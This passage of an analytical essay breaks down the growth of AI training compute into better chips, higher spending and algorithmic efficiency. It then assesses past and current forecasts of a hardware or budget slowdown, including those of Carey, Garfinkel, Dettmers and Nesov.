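| Longer training | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

The first two rows reflect higher spending, since using twice as many chips, or using them for twice as long, costs about twice as much. Faster chips also cost more, so part of their contribution comes from spending too. If developers paid about 15% more per chip each year, in line with the launch prices that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, speed per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.41 / 1.15 = 1.23 a year, which lowers the share attributed to better chips from 27% to 16%.

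The table also omits utilisation, which improved by about 1.1 times a year for the 22 models with data. Adding this gain to the gain from cheaper chips brings their share to about 22%, the same as in the calculation from costs. The close match is partly luck, since all the inputs are uncertain, but two quite different methods give similar answers.

The estimated growth in chip speed depends somewhat on the choice of years. Speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year if the data start in 2017, compared with 1.4 if they start in 2018, probably because the longer period includes more of the jump in speed from tensor cores, which arrived in 2017.

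### Adding better algorithms

Compute is only one source of progress. Researchers also develop methods that get the same result with less compute, which is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If a developer uses 5 times as much compute as last year, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown 15-fold.

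Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

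Epoch AI uses a similar rate of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Other estimates differ enormously:

- **About 4 times:** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed this in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.
- **About 6 times:** A forecaster who signs as Eli on the forum LessWrong gives 6.3 as a best guess.
- **About 10 times:** This is the median of the direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which range from 2 to 400. The paper calls the method quite unreliable.
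- **About 60 times:** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the least compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

Many of the high estimates come from choosing a level of performance, finding models that reach it with less and less compute, and fitting a line to them. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd slope. If one model appears a month after another and needs a fifth of the compute, the line implies a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, a year. Statistical models such as the one Ho and colleagues used are less erratic but rest on stronger assumptions. Theirs assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

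A newsletter post from Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models took about as much compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison suggests an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The post's best guess is higher, at 10 times a year (with an 80% interval of 2 to 50), partly because that estimate is meant to include improvements made after the main phase of training.

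Fortunately, the share of better chips does not depend very strongly on which estimate is right. The table combines several rates with the growth in spending and compute per dollar since 2020:

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Cheaper compute | More spending | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 15% | 54% | 30% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 13% | 46% | 41% |
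| 10 times | 50 times | 9% | 32% | 59% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 6% | 22% | 72% |

Cheaper compute contributed least in all four rows, while spending contributed most in some and algorithms in others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) starts from different rates, with hardware improving 1.5 times a year, spending 2.5 times and algorithms 3 times. With those rates, the same calculation gives hardware a 17% share.

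### The falling price of a benchmark score

The figures so far concern training, but people also pay to run models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token at the time. They then fitted price to date and score, so the trend describes models with equal scores. For their main results, they dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

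The table shows the factor by which the price of achieving a given score fell each year. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is a competition mathematics test.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. The price of a closed model can also fall because its owner accepts a smaller profit, which may explain much of the gap between the first two rows for AIME.

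To remove the hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But the estimate they cite, by Rahman, is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers costs by only 23%. Correcting this changes the last row to 3.5 and 3.6, and using Epoch AI's newer estimate of a 49% annual rise changes it to 3.1 for both tests. The error therefore hardly affects the conclusion that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. Depending on which rate is used, hardware accounts for about 17% to 26% of the fall in open-weight prices, similar to its share of the growth in training compute.

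The result depends far more on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than expected from better hardware alone. The threefold gain describes the best offers on the market, not the typical model. The intervals are also wide, running from 1.5 to 6.8 for the GPQA Diamond figure of 3.2. The data for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, are too sparse to show whether prices fell.

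The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are often larger, and they generate much more text as they reason. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a constant price was only about half as fast as progress regardless of price. Developers thus got better results by using more computing to run models as well as to train them.

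### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Dividing progress among chips, spending and algorithms assumes that each factor would have grown just as much without the others, which is doubtful for algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a separate study from the same MIT group, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of language network, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

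They extended these curves to the training compute of 2023 and added their estimates for other improvements:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Measured in doublings, the first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might give only about a 20-fold gain. A typical language model of 2012 took about that much compute to train, as an LSTM in Epoch AI's database used 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In doublings, a 20-fold gain is only 37% of the total gain of 3,360-fold. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the algorithmic progress appeared because developers trained with more compute.

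Part of the algorithmic progress can also be credited to better chips. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute. Nearly two thirds of that contribution, or about 26% of the total growth, depended on larger training runs. Cheaper compute accounts for 22% of the growth in compute, so it can be credited with 22% of that 26%, or about 6%. This raises its share of the growth in effective compute from 13% to 19%. Even if all algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs, the share would rise only to 22%.

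Training at larger scale can also look like algorithmic progress, even without new ideas. Suppose developers keep using the same modern transformer but train it with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to a slightly simpler transformer would stay constant. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used as the baseline.

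The study's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Its transformers had at most 29 million weights, and its estimates for 2023 assume that the trends continue over several more orders of magnitude of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930 from the same research instead of 3,360, although the scale-independent part is 2.6 in both. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data. The Epoch AI newsletter post notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

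Even some gains from data depend on earlier large training runs. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT learned from the language model BERT and kept 97% of its abilities. Training DistilBERT took only 3% as much compute as training BERT, but that figure leaves out the compute for BERT itself, which had to be trained first.

### Methods that suit GPUs

Researchers also choose methods partly because they run well on the available chips. An LSTM must process each token before it can start on the next, so it leaves much of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is therefore probably larger in training time than in FLOP, but the estimates of algorithmic efficiency count only FLOP.

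This is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery, and it makes it hard to tell how much of the progress is due to better chips. Without GPUs, the transformer would have been less attractive. But researchers would have looked for methods that suited other hardware, and nobody can know how good those would have been.

The accounts can also overstate the contribution of better chips. FlashAttention is a program that makes transformers run faster on GPUs without reducing the number of operations. It raises utilisation, so the division of training compute counts the gain as cheaper compute, although it comes from software.

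### Would budgets have grown without better chips?

When something becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Some of the growth in spending could therefore be an effect of better chips. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*. If it is constant and nothing else changes:

growth in compute = (growth in compute per dollar)^*ε*

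With an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same amount as before and simply get more compute for it. Higher values mean that cheaper compute also raises spending:

| Elasticity | Growth in compute caused by cheaper compute | Share of the actual growth of 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 22% |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 44% |
| 3 | 2.9 times | 66% |
| 4.5 | 5 times | 100% |

For cheaper compute to explain all the growth in compute use, developers would have to respond to a 10% price cut by using about 60% more compute. That response seems too strong, but an elasticity of 2, meaning about 20% more compute for the same price cut, is not obviously unreasonable. It would double the share of growth that cheaper compute explains, compared with an elasticity of 1.

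The timing suggests that other causes mattered more than better chips. Computing became cheaper for decades before 2010, but training budgets did not grow rapidly. In 2023, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year. Buyers wanted the chips because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown what large models could do. In 2026, demand stayed high even though rents for AI chips rose.

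But those models' results depended on earlier hardware. AlexNet showed the value of GPUs that a university could afford, and each success since has justified a larger budget for the next model. An elasticity describes a smooth response of demand to price, so it does not capture a threshold of affordability like this one. Chips may therefore deserve much of the credit for starting the growth in spending, even if falling prices explain little of how fast it has grown since.

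### What a small share proves

A share of 22% or 13% means that developers could not have increased compute nearly as fast on 2020 budgets, and that Moore's Law is a poor guide to the overall pace of AI progress. Moore's Law contributed even less than that share, because better chip design and shorter number formats also raised compute per dollar.

Better chips were still necessary, even though they account for a small share of the growth. At GPT-3's cost per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $3.2 billion to train instead of $500 million. Training GPT-4 in 90 days on chips running at 40% of their peak would take about 22,000 A100 GPUs, or about 1.7 million K20X GPUs from 2012. With 1.7 million GPUs, supplying power and connecting the chips would become serious obstacles.

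Cheaper compute's share of the growth in training compute also depends on how quickly everything else grows. If chips kept improving at the same rate but spending stopped growing, cheaper compute would account for all further growth. Its share since 2020 is small mainly because budgets grew so quickly.

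## What would a hardware slowdown do to AI progress?

If chips stopped improving but budgets kept growing as fast as they have since 2020, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving, it would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. Since 2018, several writers have predicted that limits on hardware or money would soon slow AI progress. It has not slowed so far, but the most careful of these predictions are about the years after 2028.

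### Three cases

Epoch AI's figures imply that spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.43-fold. Setting one or both of these factors to 1 gives three ways in which growth could slow:

| | Training compute, growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold | Effective compute, growth per year | The same, if most algorithmic gains need scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5 times | 2.9 years | 15 times | 15 times |
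| Chips stop improving | 3.5 times | 3.7 years | 10.5 times | 9 times |
| Spending stops growing | 1.43 times | 13 years | 4.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Both stop | none | never | 3 times | 1.5 times |

The fourth column assumes that better algorithms triple effective compute every year, whatever happens to hardware. This is too optimistic if, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate, 63% of past algorithmic gains appeared only because training runs grew. The last column slows that 63% in proportion to the number of times compute doubles each year. With flat spending, compute doubles about 0.5 times a year instead of 2.3, so that part of algorithmic progress continues at 22% of its former pace.

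Better chips multiply compute by 1.43 a year whether or not budgets grow, but a halt in chip progress does much more harm when budgets are flat. While budgets are growing, a halt delays a 100-fold increase in compute by about ten months, because developers who cannot buy faster chips can buy more of the old ones. Once budgets are flat, a halt ends growth in compute altogether.

The harm from a hardware slowdown would therefore show up once spending reached a limit. Suppose no developer will pay more than $100 billion for a training run, 200 times the cost of Grok 4. At the present rate of growth, costs would reach that limit in 4.2 years. A run at the limit would use about 900 times as much compute as Grok 4 if chips improved in the meantime, but only 200 times as much if they didn't. A developer who tried to keep compute growing 5-fold a year with unchanged chips would reach the limit almost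 a year earlier.

Even without such a limit, 5-fold growth may be hard to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the largest run's share of the supply doubles each year. At that rate, it would rise from 2% of a year's supply to all of it in less than six years.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, which is about 11-fold growth a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for this. At that rate compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years, and Carey assumed that its price would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The growth in cost is the difference between the two rates. In factors of ten per year, it comes to:

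1 / 0.97 − 1 / 4 = 0.78 if prices fall quickly

1 / 0.97 − 1 / 12 = 0.95 if they fall slowly

The largest experiment would then become ten times as expensive every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 years because of a small error in the formula.)

The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself. Carey estimated that it cost about $10 million, and guessed that a company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government at most $200 billion. By these estimates, companies could follow the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Special-purpose chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual decline in price, would add 3 to 4 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident. He told a US House committee that he expected the trend to last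 five more years on proven hardware.

In fact it ended almost at once:

| Model | Compute relative to AlphaGo Zero | If the 2018 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2 times | 460 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 130 times | 390,000 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3,100 times | 100 million times |

Brockman was wrong, and Carey was right that the trend could not last. But it did not end because training became too expensive. GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train, less than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. More likely, AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, which made the trend look steeper than it was. Costs then grew much more slowly than Carey had projected. Cottier and colleagues put the growth at 2.4 times a year since 2016, while Carey's figures imply 5 to 8 times a year.

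Carey also estimated when experiments would use as much compute as it takes to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Carey expected the trend to reach that level within 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close in 2025, after seven years. But estimates of the compute a brain simulation needs differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, so passing the median does not prove much about how a model compares with a person.

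In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit had contributed less to the progress they had seen, and the growth was harder to sustain than they had thought. Unless something major changed, progress should therefore slow down "pretty soon", while AI was still disappointing. Garfinkel pointed out that researchers in other fields, such as drug development, usually treat rapidly growing inputs as a bad sign.

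*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, objects to the first step. The reply treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Learning that a system used more compute than expected shows that its algorithms are worse than expected only if people already know how capable the system is. If they have underestimated its capability, the algorithms may be as good as they thought. The reply accepts that people should, by default, lower their estimate of the algorithms.

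Garfinkel's reasoning about past returns seems sound, and the growth of compute did slow, but AI progress did not. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. The index does not directly test Garfinkel's expectations for the years right after 2018, but GPT-3 appeared in those years, and few people would call progress since then disappointing.

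In the 2019 exchange, the reply's author also expected AI companies to pay for developing their own chips, and so to benefit less from falling prices than buyers of consumer chips had. A commenter answered that high demand would lead to more factories and lower costs. Both were partly right. Nvidia's margins show that AI companies do pay heavily for development, but speed per dollar still doubled about every two years.

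### Did memory hold back training?

*The Transistor Cliff*, the 2023 Asterisk article that reported transistors had stopped getting cheaper, also considers how far training compute could grow. Its most pessimistic scenario starts from DRAM bandwidth, which had grown 30-fold in 20 years, or about 19% a year. Moving data took up about 2.5 months of a six-month training run. If developers let that time double at most, the article argues, compute can grow only about as fast as bandwidth. That would allow a 3-fold increase by 2030 and a 17-fold increase by 2040, which is when GPT-5 would arrive in this scenario.

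Of the article's two other scenarios, one follows the trend in chip speed and the other follows the trend in the compute of large models. The table compares all three scenarios with the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which came out a little over two years later.

| | Growth from 2023 to 2030 | Rate per year | Growth by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by memory bandwidth | 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
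| Trend in chip speed | 128 times | 2.0 times | 5 times |
| Trend in the compute of large models | 631 times | 2.5 times | 9 times |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | | 3.9 times | 24 times |

Compute thus grew faster than in any of the scenarios and passed the memory-bound limit for 2040 about 15 years early. (OpenAI also released a model called GPT-5 in 2025, but a name is not a measure of compute.)

The memory scenario's main mistake is to treat the bandwidth of one chip as a limit on the whole training run. Each GPU has its own memory, so ten times as many GPUs provide ten times the total bandwidth. The GPUs must also exchange data with each other, but that is a separate problem and has been more manageable so far. The scenario also uses the trend for ordinary DRAM, whereas Nvidia's top GPUs use HBM, and their bandwidth grew by about 30% a year. *The Transistor Cliff* does mention HBM and better software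 as reasons the limit might not hold. Memory is a serious limit when models generate text, but the article wrongly applied that limit to training.

Its forecast for transistors may prove more accurate. It cites the chair of the IRDS, who expected photolithography, the use of light to print circuits, to reach its limits around 2029. It is too early to judge this forecast, but it is consistent with Imec's roadmap, in which the gate pitch stops shrinking for several years from about 2030.

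People who expected rapid hardware progress also made mistakes. Around 2021 there were many candidates to replace DRAM, including 3D XPoint, which was already on the market, and carbon nanotube memory. 3D XPoint has since failed commercially, and there has been little news of most of the others. Chipmakers met the demand for memory with larger stacks of ordinary DRAM dies.

### The 2023 forecast of an S-curve

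Brian's Effective Altruism Forum post complaining about people who emphasise Moore's Law was the first part of a larger argument that AI progress would level off. Brian expects the methods behind that progress to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening. Moving to specialised hardware and writing chip instructions by hand both fit this pattern, since engineers can make each gain only once. Brian concludes that these methods had stagnated or probably would within ten years, and that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down". Brian gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a less than 5% chance of arriving by 2043. AGI here means AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

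The post's claim that hardware gains will stagnate looked right for about a year, until the move to Blackwell sharply raised performance per dollar. Gains don't normally speed up just before they stagnate, but one chip generation is too little evidence to rule out stagnation, especially since part of the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic. Brian's ten-year period ends in 2033, so the claim remains open.

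Brian also warned that money would soon become a constraint. He quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters (weights) on 100,000 A100s would take three months and cost about $300 million. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that training run would use about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used five times as much compute, which would have cost $1.5 billion at the same price per FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that it cost $500 million. Better chips explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because the older estimate used hourly rental prices, which include the chip owner's profit.

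By the same estimate, training a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $30 billion and take more than two years on a million A100s. Companies have since committed sums of this size to single sites, so the constraint was real but further off than Brian thought.

Brian's post uses "speed" for speed per chip, per watt and per dollar, on the assumption that one was extremely unlikely to improve far beyond the others. That assumption was also clearly wrong. Speed per chip grew about 40 times as much as speed per dollar between 2007 and 2025, at the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's top GPUs.

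Epoch AI's index so far contradicts the claim that AI progress was slowing. Brian also advised economists to assume that AI would stay close to its 2023 capabilities, which was bad advice for the years since. But the faster progress came with reasoning models, a new way of training and using language models, so it isn't evidence against an S-curve in hardware. Brian had noted that new sources of growth sometimes make up for old ones, but considered this improbable in this case.

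In one sense, though, returns did diminish. The index rises by about the same number of points each year while training compute grows 5-fold, so each further point takes far more compute than the last. Progress can still be steady as long as compute keeps growing exponentially, but these diminishing returns would become a problem if spending stopped growing.

Nobody can score the AGI forecast before 2043 unless AGI arrives earlier. The record so far weakens the argument for the forecast, because a probability below 5% depended on progress slowing soon. Someone could still defend a low probability on other grounds, such as the difficulty of tasks that computers cannot easily check.

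### Have GPUs run out of improvements?

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) revived the argument from hardware, arguing that the gains from GPUs are largely exhausted. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has worked for years on making neural networks run in fewer bits. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), with Dettmers and his critic Dan Fu, describes his case as resting on physical constraints such as limits on moving data. One of these constraints is the von Neumann bottleneck, which arises because computers store data in one place and process it in another.

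Fu replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together will unlock "the next order of magnitude in performance". Fu leads the company's research on low-level GPU programs, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the conclusion.

An order-of-magnitude speedup is possible in theory. Better utilisation could make a training run at 40% of peak speed up to 2.5 times as fast. A B300 is also 6.2 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, so a developer who now trains in 16 bits and could move entirely to 4 bits would gain up to 15-fold from the two together. A developer who already uses 8 bits would gain up to 8-fold. Actual gains would be smaller, because no program keeps every unit busy all the time and some layers need higher precision.

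Such a gain would not refute Dettmers, because developers can get it only once. A factor of ten equals about six and a half years of improvement in compute per dollar at 43% a year. After that, progress would again depend on better chips.

Fu and Dettmers also interpret the same idle hardware differently. In the earlier example, a B300 that generates text for 64 users reaches only 14% of its peak. Fu sees the idle units as an opportunity, but they are idle because the memory cannot deliver data quickly enough, which is Dettmers's point. Software can help only if it reduces how much data the chip has to move for each token.

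Nvidia's Rubin has far more FP4 speed and memory bandwidth than the B300, which is evidence against a strong version of Dettmers's claim. The claim could still hold per dollar if Rubin's price rose as much as its performance.

### A slowdown after 2028?

Other forecasters expect chips to keep improving and budgets to stop growing. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, gives the most explicit version of this argument, based on the largest systems used to train a single model:

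| Year | System | Cost | Speed in 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4 to $5 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs | $22 to $28 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 2028, if the trend continues | | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |

Speed grew by a factor of 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026. Nesov estimates that an H100 cost about $45,000, including its share of the cost of servers and buildings, and that a Blackwell GPU, which is 2.5 times as fast, costs about $55,000. By these estimates, performance per dollar doubled in two years, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Larger budgets provided the remaining factor of about 2.4 a year.

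Nesov considers $140 billion for the 2028 system barely plausible. Two years later the trend would require $770 billion, which nobody would pay unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. If budgets stopped growing after 2028, training systems would become 1.4 times as fast each year instead of 3.55 times. They would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, and the next factor of 2,000 would take 22 years.

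This is the second of the three cases above. Nesov starts from 3.55 rather than 5 because the speed of a system does not account for training runs getting longer. Longer runs also cost more, so spending on training grew faster than the cost of the systems. Both calculations give almost the same rate for compute per dollar, and therefore similar estimates of what would remain.

One objection in the replies to Nesov's post is that Nvidia's high margins could shrink, so the same budget would buy more. Nesov calculates that removing every avoidable margin would lower the cost of a system by about 60% and save less than three of the 22 years. Another commenter multiplies the growth in chip production (1.3 times a year) by the growth in chip efficiency (1.2 times), which gives about 1.55. Nesov accepts a similar figure, assuming budgets still grow by 10% a year. At that rate, the second factor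 of 2,000 would take about 17 years and arrive around 2045.

A third objection is that chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so flat spending on chips might mean flat research budgets, and the 1.4 itself could fall towards 1. The second case would then turn into the third, in which both stop. Nesov replied that spending would probably not become completely flat and that the current boom's effects on chip technology may take years to appear. He uses 1.4 because the trend has lasted so long, and doesn't claim to know which technologies will continue it.

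A slowdown in compute growth would also take time to affect AI models. One commenter guessed that if compute stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two to three years to halve, because companies could still learn to make better use of the chips they had. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, slower progress might not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

Datacenter growth since then has partly matched Nesov's trend. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI datacenter in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than the 1.1 million in Nesov's table. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028, growth of about 2.2 times a year, while Nesov's figure for 2028 corresponds to 15 million. The slowdown might therefore begin before 2028, although a company could train one model across several sites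 or build a larger site that nobody has announced.

### What the forecasts to 2030 assume about chips

Forecasters who expect rapid growth until 2030 mostly agree that this growth will be hard to sustain afterwards. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the main trends are set to last through 2030. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that investment in compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond that year, so either AI will become good enough by then to speed up its own development or progress will slow. This is close to Nesov's position, and the main disagreement is about how capable AI will be when spending stops growing.

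These forecasts also depend on better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Suppose performance per dollar would otherwise grow by 40% a year, or 5.4-fold from 2025 to 2030. Without that growth, a system of the same speed would cost about $1.1 trillion. Chip progress therefore matters before 2030 too, mainly because it determines whether the next increase in compute is affordable.

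Growth may also slow gradually instead of stopping at a fixed budget. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger investments take longer to pay off. Developers can rent enough GPUs for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP almost immediately, but an investment of around $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors would have to commit that money long before they saw what the previous generation of models could do.

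All of this relies on trends in GPU specifications, which may become less useful. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that these specifications measure theoretical peaks and are hard to compare between different kinds of chip, so future growth will depend more on which designs succeed. The 1.4 figure could be too low if a new design succeeds, or too high if number formats stop getting shorter.

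The choice of rate has little effect as long as budgets grow. Over three years of 3.5-fold growth in spending, compute grows 43-fold if chips do not improve and about 118-fold at Nesov's rate. The table shows what the different views would mean over ten years of flat spending:

| Assumption about hardware | Growth in training compute over ten years |
|---|---|
| No further improvement, a strict reading of Dettmers | none |
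| A single tenfold gain from better use of chips, as Fu expects | 10 times |
| 1.4 times a year, as Nesov assumes | 29 times |
| 1.49 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate since 2023 | 54 times |

At the present rate of 5 times a year, compute would pass the highest of these figures in two and a half years.
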